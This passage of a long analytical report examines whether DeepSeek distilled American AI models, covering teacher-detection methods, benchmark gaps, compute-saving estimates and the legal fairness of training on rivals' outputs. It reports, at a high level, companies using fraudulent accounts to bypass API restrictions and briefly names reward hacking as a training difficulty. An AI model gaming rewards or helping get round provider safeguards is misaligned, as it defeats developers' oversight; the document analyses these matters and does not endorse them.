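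R1's similarity to o1-preview, the early version of o1, is weak evidence that it learned from OpenAI. On mathematics, R1 scored 4.68 for similarity to o1-preview, higher than the finished o1's 4.50, but the same measure performs badly on models whose teacher is known. The Llama 70B student that DeepSeek trained on R1's text scored only 3.78 for similarity to R1 and 3.76 for similarity to o1-preview, so its scores barely distinguish its real teacher from another reasoning model. R1's high score may largely reflect that two strong models solve a mathematics problem correctly and set out the solution in a similar way.

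Lee and colleagues checked that similarity rises with training by fine-tuning a small Qwen model on the evaluation data. Its similarity score on general questions rose from 3.55 after one pass to 4.22 after three. The measure can therefore detect a model trained on the test answers, but that is much easier than detecting a teacher from unrelated text.

Other comparisons don't point to the same teacher. *A Comparison of DeepSeek and Other LLMs* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared five models on text-classification tasks and found DeepSeek's output closest to Gemini's and Claude's, which were even closer to each other.

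### Writing style

Models from different companies can produce similar text even if neither was distilled from the other. They train on many of the same web pages, and DeepSeek says V3's pretraining text included answers from OpenAI's models. Companies may also buy examples from the same data vendors, and they use similar post-training methods, which reward answers that human raters and AI judges prefer. A useful test of style therefore has to find traits specific to one company's models.

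*Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) reports that a classifier identified text by V3 and GPT-4o less accurately than text by other models. This would be consistent with the two models having similar styles, but it doesn't show why they would be similar.

In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had 34 models from 11 companies write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, then asked five leading AI models to name the author of each text without a list of candidates. The best three named the right company for about 98% or more of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. For texts from the other eight companies, the best model was right only 35% of the time.

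Some of the mistakes were consistent. The three best detectives attributed at least 89% of texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude, and most texts by xAI's Grok 4.7, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max and two MiniMax models to GPT. A detective may also name a famous company because it doesn't recognise a new model, and Desai and colleagues think this explains most cases in which detectives attributed an open-weight model's text to Claude.

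Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were exceptions, because the detectives found particular habits of Claude's in their writing, such as dry wit, that had been much rarer in earlier Kimi and GLM models. One detective had recognised 93% of Kimi K2.5's texts as Moonshot's. The researchers found the same shifts in a statistical analysis of the writing, even after removing the dense style that recent models share. Training on web text would probably change a company's style more gradually and bring it less close to any one rival's.

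These results are consistent with reports that some of the companies distilled American models, and Elon Musk has testified that xAI "partly" distilled OpenAI's. But a different version of Grok made almost no false claims in Krishna and Jain's identity test, so a distilled model may pick up its teacher's style without claiming to be its teacher. DeepSeek is not among the companies whose models Desai and colleagues single out for sharing an American model's traits. Even if it were, that would not show that its capabilities came from distillation, because early experiments with ChatGPT imitators showed that a model can pick up another's style while gaining little of its ability.

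### Comparing a model with its predecessor

A more precise method measures how a model has changed. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare a suspected student with an earlier model from the same family. If the later model has trained on a teacher's text, that text should have become easier for it to predict. For a teacher's answer *y*, the score is

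f = ℓ_R(y) − ℓ_S(y)

where ℓ is the average of −log *p* over the answer's tokens, *R* is the earlier model and *S* is the suspected student. Suppose that ℓ falls from 1.20 to 0.90 on one teacher's text and from 1.10 to 0.95 on another's. The scores are 0.30 and 0.15, which points to the first teacher. Subtracting the earlier model's result removes much of the similarity that the family already had, including similarity from web text in a shared base model.

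The method picked the right teacher for all 19 students the researchers trained themselves. It also picked R1 from ten candidates as the teacher of seven public models known to have been trained on R1's output. In one experiment, the signal appeared after only 32 training examples.

It is harder to tell whether a model had any teacher at all, because one candidate always ranks first. Rawat and colleagues require the leading candidate to beat the next by a minimum margin. They tested this by setting the margin without using any students of a particular teacher, then removing that teacher from the list of candidates. The method wrongly identified another model as the teacher in five of 19 cases.

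The researchers also tested R1, and o1 and Alibaba's QwQ ranked near the top. They call these results a preliminary exploration that cannot support definitive conclusions. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which has an interest in the answer, though other researchers can check the published code. QwQ's high rank also has a possible innocent explanation, because DeepSeek could have used QwQ's open weights without sending OpenAI a request. If QwQ had learned from o1, some of o1's traits would then have reached R1 indirectly.

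A bigger problem is that OpenAI hides o1's reasoning. When Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers to identify models distilled from it, the method's accuracy fell from 100% to zero. The method is therefore least reliable for testing OpenAI's accusation about R1.

Rawat and colleagues found one clue that doesn't depend on ranking teacher models. The o1 and o3 models often use unusual typographical characters, and students trained on o1's text do too. On a test of this trait, four such students scored between 0.057 and 0.073, while most models not expected to have learned from o1 scored close to zero or below. But Google's Gemma 3 12B scored 0.037, so the trait can appear in a weaker form without known distillation. The researchers treat it as a cue rather than proof.

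A watermark could provide better evidence. The owner of a teacher model can use a secret key to shift the model's word choices slightly, in a pattern that readers won't notice. According to *Watermark Basins* (2026), earlier research found that student models trained on watermarked text retain a trace specific to the key. Web text, a shared vendor or similar training methods would reproduce that trace only if they passed on the teacher's output. But the owner has to add the watermark before anyone collects the text, and later training can weaken the trace.

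### How far DeepSeek trails

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested DeepSeek's models several times. In September 2025, it found that the best American model beat DeepSeek-V3.1 on almost every test. The gap was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) put V4-Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, at roughly the level of GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months.

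DeepSeek has since released V4.1-Flash. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) reported that the model's headline scores beat those of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, but that early outside evidence pointed to good value for money rather than a clear lead in ability. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beats the 1.6T Pro model* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reported that it scored 40 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ahead of an updated V4-Pro with about three times as many parameters.

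The gap looks smallest on LiveBench, a collection of tests. V4.1-Flash scored 81.1 on it in September, and the best model, from Anthropic, scored 83.4. A Bloomberg Intelligence analyst concluded that the American lead had shrunk to 3%, from about 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year, according to *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

A small difference in scores can hide a large difference in ability. CAISI uses a statistical model in which the chance that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is

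p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

LiveBench's 3% doesn't contradict a lag of several months, because the same difference in ability produces a smaller gap in scores on an easier test. Suppose one model's odds of solving any given task are three times another's, which is about the difference CAISI found between Claude Opus 4.6 and V4-Pro. If the weaker model solves 50% of the tasks on a hard test, the stronger one solves 75%. On an easier test where the weaker model solves 90%, the stronger one solves 96%. The 3% and the lag also describe different DeepSeek models.

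Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests. In April 2026, Epoch found that Chinese models had not fallen far behind the frontier on the index, and that open-weight models had trailed by a roughly constant interval.

### Public and held-out tests

A model can do well on a public test because its training data included the questions or because its developer practised similar ones. Testers avoid the first problem with held-out tasks, which they keep private. CAISI used two such tests, PortBench, in which a model rewrites software tools in another programming language, and ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that only a few outsiders may have seen. The first row below averages six other tests of software repair, science and mathematics.

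| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | V4-Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six other tests | 92% | 87% | 88% | 85% |
| Cybersecurity challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| PortBench (held-out) | 78% | 60% | 44% | 41% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (held-out) | 79% | 63% | 46% | |

V4-Pro matched Opus 4.6 on the six tests in the first row but scored 16 to 17 points lower on the held-out tests. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, so it is unlikely to have picked them to make V4-Pro look weak. It also probably ran the model correctly, because it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on one science test.

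The White House considers this pattern typical of distillation. In a memorandum of 23 April 2026, it wrote that models from unauthorised distillation "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost" without matching the original's full performance. V4-Pro's results fit this description, but so would those of a model from any developer that concentrated on well-known tests. The held-out tests also involve different kinds of task from most of the others. They include rewriting a whole program, which takes many steps, and solving abstract puzzles, where practice in contest mathematics helps little. V4-Pro also did badly on the cybersecurity challenges, which CAISI drew from a platform run by Arizona State University and does not list as held-out. The type of task may therefore affect the results as much as whether the test was held out.

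If distillation transfers reasoning better than facts, a distilled model should be relatively weak in knowledge. V4-Pro shows no such weakness in CAISI's results. It scored 90% on GPQA Diamond, which requires both knowledge and reasoning, compared with 91% for Opus 4.6. It was much weaker on ARC-AGI-2, which requires reasoning but little knowledge. But these tests don't measure plain factual recall, and V4-Pro should know many facts from its own pretraining whether or not it was distilled.

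Such profiles are hard to interpret. V4-Pro's scores are close to those of GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller OpenAI model, on almost every test. This resemblance could come from distillation, which Epoch AI assumes OpenAI uses for its "mini" models. It could just as well come from a smaller budget, because GPT-5.4 mini is also a cheaper model that presumably took less computing power.

### From lag to distillation

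Some people reason that distilled models lag behind their teachers, that DeepSeek lags behind American models, and that DeepSeek's models are therefore distilled. The conclusion doesn't follow, because other things also cause a lag. How far the lag should change anyone's mind depends on how much more likely it is with distillation than without:

odds after seeing the lag = odds before × P(lag | distilled) / P(lag | not distilled)

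Suppose DeepSeek had a 95% chance of lagging if it had distilled and a 90% chance if it had not. Someone who thought distillation was 50% likely should then raise that estimate to 51% after seeing DeepSeek lag.

DeepSeek would probably lag anyway. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and, much more speculatively, that o1 took ten times as much. Chinese companies also have less computing power for experiments, which account for most of the computing at AI companies, and American export rules limit the chips they can buy. They often start later too. Epoch AI points out that even a company that understood a rival's new method on the day of release would have to train its own model, which might take three months while the rival kept improving.

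Distillation could make the lag shorter, because it lets a company catch up at lower cost. We therefore can't tell from the size of the lag how much distillation contributed unless we know how long the lag would have been without distillation. Epoch AI tentatively attributes the steadiness of the lag, which Mahmood emphasised to Congress, to a largely unchanged gap in computing power.

The premise that distilled models always lag is also doubtful. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, quotes the White House memorandum and argues that this premise no longer holds consistently. His private test contains ten scenarios that require a model to find and exploit real security flaws, including one that let attackers take over accounts at a major American bank. Zhipu's GLM 5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus both did better on this test than Claude Opus 4.6,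 the model GLM 5.1 was allegedly distilled from.

Because the flaws were not public, the models could not have memorised them. But the test had only ten scenarios, and a teacher may also score lower if its developer trained it to avoid hacking. The newer Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 still beat GLM 5.1. If the allegation about GLM 5.1 is true, a student surpassed its teacher at a valuable skill outside the public benchmarks.

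### Results that could separate the causes

A test can distinguish distillation from other explanations only if it measures something that less computing power, a late start and AI-written web pages would not produce.

| Result | If DeepSeek distilled one US model | If it did not |
|---|---|---|
| A lag of several months | Likely | Likely, because of less computing power |
| A wrong name or a general chatbot style | Possible | Possible, because of web text |
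| A sudden shift towards one model's particular habits, soon after that model's release | Likely, if the student trained on enough of its text | Unlikely |
| A secret watermark | Likely, if the teacher's text carried one | Very unlikely, except through copied text |
| Sudden gains on held-out tasks, mainly in skills DeepSeek had asked the US model about | Likely, if the data helped | Possible, if DeepSeek trained those skills itself |

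The third and fourth rows concern whether DeepSeek distilled a model. Rawat and colleagues looked for a change of this kind in R1, but their results were inconclusive. Desai and colleagues found clearer shifts in the writing of other companies' models.

The last row is about how much distillation helped. Anthropic reported heavy use of Claude by DeepSeek in July 2026, some of it through coding tools. One could test the DeepSeek models released before and after that month on held-out programming tasks and on skills that DeepSeek had not asked Claude about, and check the later model for Claude's habits. A larger gain in programming than in those skills, together with a shift towards Claude's habits, would be much better evidence than the overall lag. But V4.1-Flash also differs from V4-Pro in size and design, so the comparison would still need a similar model trained without Claude's text.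 CAISI measured DeepSeek's abilities, and Rawat and colleagues looked for signs of a teacher model in R1, but no published test appears to have done both for a DeepSeek model.

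## Estimates of how much distillation saves

Nobody has published the paired training runs that would measure how much DeepSeek gained from American models, so existing estimates are inferred from other evidence. The most explicit estimate came from Epoch AI in April 2026. Epoch AI thinks distillation may let a company nearly match a leading model's broad abilities with several times less computing power, but it calls the evidence for this patchy and weak. The saving could be much larger for a company that wants only a few narrow skills. Even so, Epoch AI doubts that distillation can make up for having a tenth of a rival's computing power.

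Epoch AI examined how companies with few chips can compete. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A poorer company can invent better methods, copy a richer company's methods or train on its models' outputs (distillation), but these narrow the gap only if they help the poorer company more. Epoch AI thinks invention tends to favour rich companies, which can afford more experiments, and that rich and poor companies copy each other. It finds distillation the most promising option for a poorer company, but OpenAI also distils its own models, so richer companies can get some of the same saving.

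### Qwen students, Olmo 3 and mini models

Epoch AI first looked at how much pretraining compute a model would need, without distillation, to score as well as the Qwen models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. The distilled models seemed to need several times less compute for their GPQA Diamond scores and at least a hundred times less for their MATH scores. Epoch AI finds such a large difference between the two tests suspicious and doesn't treat either saving as typical.

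Expressing distillation's gain as equivalent pretraining compute probably exaggerates the teacher's contribution, because RL can produce similar gains without a teacher. By the same measure, the $202,000 of RL that produced R1-Zero would appear to have saved a very large amount of pretraining. For DeepSeek, it is more useful to compare distillation with RL on the same base model. Distillation's lead in that comparison would probably be smaller for a model of V3's size.

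Epoch AI also says in a note that the Qwen students learned from R1's probabilities over tokens, but DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 text examples. If the paper is right, the experiment is closer to what a company can do with text from an API than Epoch AI assumed. It still differs from distilling o1, because R1's examples included full reasoning traces, which o1's API does not return.

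The second piece of evidence is Olmo 3, which outperformed the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. For models of equal size, this means about a sixth of the pretraining compute. Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper limit on what distillation contributed, since distillation was only one part of the training process. But this assumes the competing models were not distilled themselves, and some open models were, including Alibaba's smaller Qwen3 models. If Olmo 3's competitors were also distilled, the comparison could understate how much distillation helps compared with training without a teacher.

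Generating a teacher's text also takes substantial computing power, which a count of training tokens leaves out. Lambert says in Interconnects that the Olmo 3 project used cloud credits and millions of GPU hours on the Frontier supercomputer for synthetic data. V3's entire final run took 2.8 million GPU hours, though on different chips. A company that queries a rival's API doesn't need its own chips for this, because the rival's chips generate the text.

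OpenAI's "mini" models are the third piece of evidence. Epoch AI infers from their speed that they may have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from, yet they score only slightly lower on many tests. Fewer parameters make a model cheaper to run, but OpenAI hasn't published what the mini models cost to train. OpenAI also has its teacher models' full probabilities and hidden reasoning, which its API customers don't get. Some developers train the student alongside the teacher, as Meta did with some Llama 4 models. Epoch AI thinks an outside company would find this much harder, because the student has to be trained on as much data as the teacher.

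In all three examples, the student is small compared with its teacher or with DeepSeek's flagship models, so they are a poor guide to what V3 gained from distillation.

### The compute gap between R1 and o1

Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and o1 took ten times as much, 4 × 10²⁵. The R1 estimate is fairly reliable if DeepSeek reported its token count accurately. V3's pretraining accounts for up to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and R1's further training used about 5% as much compute as V3's.

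Epoch AI calls the o1 figure a "speculative guesstimate". It is based on the assumptions that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and spent relatively little compute on post-training. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model. The real gap was larger if o1 needed a lot of RL, and smaller if GPT-4o took less compute to train than outsiders think.

The tenfold figure can still illustrate how much distillation might explain. Suppose that distillation reduced the compute DeepSeek needed by a factor of *d*, and all other advantages together reduced it by a factor of *r*. Then

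d × r = 10

and distillation's share of the gap is

log d / log 10

Logarithms are appropriate because the savings multiply. Two improvements that each cut compute by a factor of 3.16 together produce a tenfold saving, so each should get half the credit. Subtraction would give 76% of the credit to whichever came first.

| Assumed saving from distillation | Saving left for everything else | Distillation's share of the gap |
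|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 6.7 times | 18% |
| 3 times | 3.3 times | 48% |
| 5 times | 2 times | 70% |

These savings are hypothetical, and Epoch AI did not make this calculation for R1. The shares also depend heavily on the guess about o1. With a threefold saving, distillation would explain 68% of a fivefold gap but 37% of a twentyfold one.

Ordinary progress must also account for part of the same gap. OpenAI released GPT-4o seven months before DeepSeek released V3. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three to six a year, seven months of progress would reduce it by a factor of 1.9 to 2.8. Multiplying that by a fivefold saving from distillation would give a total reduction of 9.5 to 14 times, leaving little or nothing for DeepSeek's own design choices to explain. But the two savings may overlap, because part of the industry's progress comes from better synthetic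 data.

The calculation also leaves out much of DeepSeek's engineering. Using 8-bit numbers and keeping chips busy reduce the cost of each operation but not the number of operations. R1 also may not have closed the whole gap, because matching o1 on well-known tests doesn't show that it was as good at everything else.

For the original V3 and R1, the saving was most plausibly at the bottom of the range and could have been even smaller, because OpenAI hid o1's reasoning and DeepSeek says R1-Zero needed no reasoning traces. A larger saving is more plausible for models that DeepSeek trained after July 2026, when Anthropic detected heavy use of Claude.

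### Cost, time and the highest level reachable

Distillation could explain a large share of the compute gap and still have saved DeepSeek little money. By DeepSeek's figures, the final training of V3 and R1 cost $5.87 million. If distillation cut the necessary compute by a factor of 1.5, training without it would have cost another $2.9 million. The extra cost would be $11.7 million for a factor of three and $23.5 million for a factor of five. SemiAnalysis put the cost of DeepSeek's servers at about $1.6 billion, so even the largest of these savings would be about 1.5% of that.

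The total could be higher if distillation also helped DeepSeek avoid failed experiments. Some evidence suggests that this extra saving is not very large. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, although Anthropic has accused both of distilling Claude.

Any time that distillation saved might matter more to DeepSeek than the money. If distillation reduced the training needed by a factor of 1.5, doing the extra training on V3's 2,048 chips would have taken about one month. It would have taken four months for a factor of three and eight months for a factor of five. DeepSeek could have shortened the delay by using more chips, if it had them to spare.

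Even a delay of a few months would be significant compared with the gap between Chinese and American models. Chinese models have trailed by between four and 14 months since 2023, according to Epoch AI's data. But distillation's effect is hard to find in the history of that gap. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, gives approximate scores on Epoch AI's index for each country's best models in its report *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. The gap in those scores shrinks from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grows to 9 by November 2025.

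Most of the narrowing therefore came before the campaigns for which Anthropic has published figures. Earlier, uncounted distillation could have contributed, since Microsoft's researchers reported suspicious traffic in 2024. The gap widened during 2025, when US agencies say DeepSeek was distilling American models, but American companies may have advanced faster that year. SCSP acknowledges that benchmark scores can't separate Chinese engineering from the effects of distillation.

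Companies can also catch up quickly without a rival's outputs. AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, had an academic competitor within seven months, before Google DeepMind published the details of its method. The competitor, RoseTTAFold, scored 80.3% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90.2%, and Epoch AI estimates that it took about half as much compute. Its developers knew only the general outline of the design and that the approach worked. DeepSeek had a similar advantage after September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1 and showed that training a model to reason at length could succeed.

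Epoch AI thinks that distillation and copying other companies' methods mainly help a company catch up, and that overtaking the leaders requires new methods of its own. But a company that has caught up cheaply has more resources left to develop such methods. Earlier experiments also showed that RL can take a student model past its teacher.

American companies can also limit the choice of teachers by withholding their best models. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it doesn't offer to the general public. New models also take time to affect their students. In a later newsletter post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert argues that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 probably came out too late to have helped train Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Zhipu's GLM-5.2.

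### A central strategy or a head start

US agencies and some American companies think distillation's contribution is large. According to CyberInsider, the agencies that called distillation the core of Chinese AI development also said it shortens development time, but they did not say by how much. An article in Just Security argues that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone", which would be true even if distillation contributed very little. The same article quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, who calls distillation "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress.

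Anthropic says its research found that the benefits of distillation extend beyond the tasks in the training text, because a student model that learns to reason better improves at almost everything. By this argument, a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber work even if the exchanges it was trained on contained little about those subjects. Anthropic has not published scores or training details that would let others check the size of this effect. The effect is plausible, though, since Hu and colleagues' student model also improved on science questions after training only on mathematics. If Anthropic is right, tests limited to the skills a company copied would underestimate how much it gained.

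Lambert thinks the effect is smaller and shrinking. In his later post, he argues that teacher text matters most in late pretraining and SFT, where it gives the student its first examples of how to reason. After that, the developer has to generate and filter more data, correct the model's behaviour and run extensive RL on the model's own attempts. As companies spend more on RL, SFT accounts for a smaller share of the final performance, and so does the teacher.

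The technology analyst Ben Thompson had argued that Chinese companies distil during RL and that distillation is becoming more important. Lambert replied that using the strongest American models as graders during RL would cost too much and wouldn't help enough. Anthropic's September report partly supports Thompson's argument. It says Xiaomi used Claude to produce data for both SFT and RL, and Zhipu used it to judge model outputs, filter training data and write tasks. These uses could let a teacher model contribute throughout post-training, but Anthropic does not measure how much they improved the finished models.

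The disagreement is partly about what limits RL. If the main difficulty is getting a model to produce its first correct attempts, a few good traces can make a large difference. For a strong base model, the harder problems are usually finding varied tasks, checking answers reliably and preventing reward hacking. A teacher's solutions help little with these, although a teacher that writes tasks and tests can help. DeepSeek's experience with R1-Zero and R1 fits this account.

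Lambert does expect large gains when a company enters a field where its models are weak. His example is CritPt, a test of research-level physics on which American models were far ahead. A company could collect prompts, buy solutions from a leading model and use them for a first round of supervised fine-tuning. Even then, he says, the strongest model may not be the best teacher, because researchers working on open reasoning datasets have struggled to improve their results by switching to stronger teachers.

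In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Kyle Chan calls distillation an important problem but attributes the competitiveness of Chinese models to a "fundamental capability" in the companies that make them. The LessWrong post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), by tilmanr and Schaeffer, calls distillation's influence "plausibly significant" but lists it among several ways Chinese companies benefit from the United States, along with smuggled chips, purchased RL environments, espionage, returning employees and the use of American models as assistants. An estimate that credits distillation with all of these benefits would therefore be too high.

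### Scarce chips and scarce data

In February, Lambert described distillation as a way to get more computing power. Export rules limit the supply of chips, so a Chinese company may have more money than it can spend on them. If it pays for an American API, it can generate data on the American company's chips. Getting around an API's restrictions is also much easier than smuggling and setting up tens of thousands of GPUs, and the Chinese company pays only for what it uses. On this view, distillation could be valuable to DeepSeek even when generating the same data itself would cost less.

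Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, thinks the main shortage is data. After visiting several Chinese AI companies, he reported that China has no full equivalent of Scale, Surge or Mercor, American firms that pay professionals to write and grade training examples. One company he visited had tried Chinese suppliers and found their work poor and unreliable. Xu calls distillation a shortcut for independent companies such as DeepSeek, which lack the customer data that Alibaba or Xiaomi can get from their other businesses.

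Later evidence fits only part of this explanation. Xu noted that Anthropic had so far accused only independent companies, but in its September report Anthropic attributed the largest campaign it had ever measured to Alibaba and also named Xiaomi. Large companies evidently found Claude's text useful even though they had their own data. This isn't surprising, because records of people shopping or watching videos contain few worked examples of software engineering.

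Lambert's and Xu's explanations lead to different predictions about what would happen if DeepSeek lost access to American models. If DeepSeek is mainly short of chips, it would have to divert computing power from other work for as long as the shortage lasted. If it is mainly short of data, suppliers could grow to meet the demand. Xu expects the loss to be a temporary setback because building a data industry is far easier than building advanced chipmaking machines.

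### What DeepSeek could have used instead

Human experts are the most obvious substitute for a teacher model, and American companies spend heavily on them. If an expert took an hour to write each example and charged $50, the roughly 800,000 examples in R1's SFT dataset would cost $40 million, almost seven times the combined cost of V3 and R1. At the same rate, 1,000 examples would cost $50,000. Since a few hundred traces can greatly improve a base model, DeepSeek could have paid for a small starting set and then used its own models to generate the rest.

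What DeepSeek spends to get correct solutions from its own models depends on how often they succeed. Suppose each attempt takes 10,000 tokens, at the $2.19 per million tokens DeepSeek charged for R1.

| Success rate per attempt | Attempts for a 95% chance of one success | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | $1.29 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $66 |

For 10,000 problems, the total would be about $13,000 at the higher success rate and $656,000 at the lower one. DeepSeek's own costs were presumably below its prices, but the ratio between the two totals would be the same. A teacher that usually solved the problems would therefore save little money where DeepSeek's model already succeeded one time in 20, and a great deal where it hardly ever succeeded.

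By late 2024, DeepSeek's own models and Alibaba's QwQ could supply usable solutions to mathematics and programming problems. For general conversation, DeepSeek could have used human annotators or V3's judgments, but GPT-4o would have provided polished answers quickly.

DeepSeek could also have spent more on RL, since R1-Zero was still improving late in its training. But extra RL is less practical for long software projects, which are slow to test. A record of Claude completing such a project would be harder to replace than a record of o1 solving a contest problem, at least until DeepSeek had a good coding model of its own.

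Open-weight models have since become better substitutes. Lambert suggests they may even be easier to learn from than closed ones, because researchers can modify them and experiment freely. As they improve, losing access to Claude or GPT would set DeepSeek back less in fields where open models are already strong. American models would remain most useful where they are furthest ahead.

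## Whether the advantage would be unfair

DeepSeek could have gained a great deal from American models without doing anything unfair, or broken its rivals' rules for almost no benefit. The charge of an unfair advantage has four premises:

- DeepSeek trained its models on the outputs of American models.
- In doing so, it broke rules that applied to it.
- It gained something it would otherwise have had to pay for.
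- Its competitors paid that cost themselves, or kept to the rules.

The size of the gain matters when critics say that DeepSeek owes its success to other companies' work, but it doesn't affect whether DeepSeek trained on the outputs or broke a rule. Suppose its staff used false accounts to collect 1,000 worked solutions that experts would have charged $50,000 to write. This would be just as deceptive as if the solutions had saved $50 million, but saving $50,000 would hardly give a company of DeepSeek's size a competitive advantage.

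V3 could also have benefited without any wrongdoing by DeepSeek, if the web pages it was trained on included text from OpenAI's models. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, by the law professors Henderson and Lemley (2024), points out that a company's terms bind only the people who deal with it. If a user posts a model's answers online, a competitor who finds them there has made no agreement with the company.

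Whether the advantage would be unfair depends on the competitor. OpenAI and Anthropic paid to develop the models that DeepSeek allegedly used. But xAI and several Chinese developers reportedly distilled American models too, so DeepSeek would have gained little advantage over them by doing the same. Small developers that obeyed the terms may have the strongest complaint. According to Interconnects, American academics and builders of open models worried about these restrictions for years, until about 2024.

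### Terms, false accounts and development costs

Most large AI companies forbid customers to use their models' outputs to train competing models. Henderson and Lemley quote OpenAI's terms from March 2023, which ruled out using output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". Google had a similar rule, and Microsoft forbade using data from its Copilot services to improve any other AI service, even indirectly. Meta once barred developers from using Llama's output to improve other language models, but it lifted that ban with Llama 3.1.

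According to *License to Distill*, a legal analysis by the investment firm Variant, Anthropic also requires customers to give accurate account information and forbids them to share credentials, resell access without approval or bypass protective measures. If Anthropic is right about the fraudulent accounts, DeepSeek broke these rules as well as the ban on training competitors. If DeepSeek passed its own customers' requests to Claude without telling them, it also wronged those customers, but that is separate from any wrong to Anthropic.

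The deception matters because Anthropic could have refused to sell to a competitor, or charged far more, if it had known who was buying. DeepSeek or its resellers may well have paid for the exchanges, but at prices Anthropic set for ordinary customers.

American companies spend billions on computing and try to recover the money through subscriptions and API fees. Just Security also argues that they have less chance of doing so if a competitor can extract a model's abilities cheaply and then give the results away.

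This argument can't rest on cost alone, because companies that come second usually spend less than pioneers. The academics who built RoseTTAFold, for example, benefited from knowing that AlphaFold 2 had worked, and that needn't be considered unfair. Variant notes that trade secret law lets people study and reverse engineer a product only if they acquired it fairly. By that standard, the false accounts are a better ground for complaint than the money saved.

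The ban on training competitors may itself be unfair. Henderson and Lemley consider such restrictions harmful as a matter of public policy. In *Crowder v. LinkedIn*, a federal court let a monopolisation claim proceed on allegations that LinkedIn gave potential competitors access to its API only if they promised not to compete. The court did not decide whether such a condition is illegal. A distiller challenging Anthropic's terms would also have to show harm to competition as a whole, which could be difficult when customers can choose among several AI companies.

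### Whether anyone owns the outputs

OpenAI and Anthropic probably have no copyright in the text their models write. American copyright protects works by human authors, and the US Copyright Office has repeatedly said that AI-generated material on its own doesn't qualify. Anthropic also assigns any rights it may have in Claude's outputs to the user.

Variant considers two other things Anthropic might claim to own. One is the model's weights, but a distiller never sees them, and a training program sets their values. The other is Anthropic's selection of training data, but the outputs don't reveal which data Anthropic selected, and most of the text belongs to other people.

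Some scholars disagree about authorship. Variant cites an article by Jane Ginsburg and Luke Ali Budiardjo, who argue that the person who built a model or the person who requested an output can often claim to be the output's author. This might not help Anthropic, because the person who requested the output could be a DeepSeek employee.

Henderson and Lemley compare restrictions on outputs to a dictionary publisher telling readers how they may use the words they learn. The comparison makes "theft" seem like the wrong word for training on outputs. It is less persuasive when someone uses a false identity to get access, since dictionary readers don't normally need one. A company can object to how someone obtained outputs even if nobody owns them.

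### American companies' own training data

American developers also trained on text without its authors' consent. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Ltgn v. AI cs in United States* (2026) lists 139 copyright suits against AI companies as of 31 August. More have followed, including one against OpenAI by the publisher of USA Today, according to Law360's *USA Today Adds To Pile Of Newspaper Suits Against OpenAI*.

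In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued over books that Anthropic had used to train Claude. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that the training was fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. But he ruled that Anthropic "had no entitlement to use pirated copies for its central library" (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works, according to *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

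Just Security replies that the two cases differ because authors can sue American AI companies in American courts, and because the Chinese companies used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts. The first difference is real, and Anthropic has paid for some of its conduct, but victims' ability to get compensation doesn't determine whether the original conduct was fair. The second is a better distinction, though Reddit has accused Anthropic of something similar. Its 2025 lawsuit alleges that Anthropic bypassed technical safeguards to collect Reddit users' posts, in breach of Reddit's user agreement.

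A distilled model may also do more direct commercial harm than a model trained on books. The distilled model can take customers from its teacher, while few people use a chatbot in place of a particular novel. Judges have disagreed about how much this kind of harm matters. Alsup compared authors' fears of competition from AI to complaints about "training schoolchildren to write well", as PYMNTS reported. Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case but warned that AI-generated work could flood the market and discourage human authors.

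American companies' own conduct weakens the premise that DeepSeek's competitors followed the rules, though it doesn't entitle DeepSeek to deceive them. OpenAI and Anthropic can't consistently argue that training on someone's text always requires consent, but they can still object to anyone lying to gain access, provided they don't do it themselves.

### Common practice and weak enforcement

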